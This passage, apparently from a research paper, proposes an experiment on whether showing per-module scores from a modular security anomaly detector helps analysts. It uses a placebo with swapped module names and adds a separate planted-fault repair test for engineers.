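None of these experiments isolates the effect of modular design. ContextBuddy comes closest, because it groups features into categories that resemble modules, but it tested feature selection rather than splitting a detector into modules.

A direct test would use one modular detector and change only what analysts see. For the workstation, one display would show only the total score of 0.795. Another would also show the separate scores for scanning, unusual logins and large data transfers. A placebo would show the same three scores with their names swapped, so that the 0.95 for scanning appeared under "large data transfers". If analysts did as well with the wrong names as with the right ones, the names would not be helping them.

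The test should include alerts where one module is wrong and the others are right. Analysts who see each module's score might notice the conflict, or they might follow the highest score and stop looking. The test should also record which logs analysts open, since naming the correct module could lead them to the right evidence faster even if their final decisions stay the same. Engineers need a separate experiment in which they look for a planted fault in either a modular or a single detector, because faster repair is a large part of the case for modules and a test of triage decisions cannot measure it.
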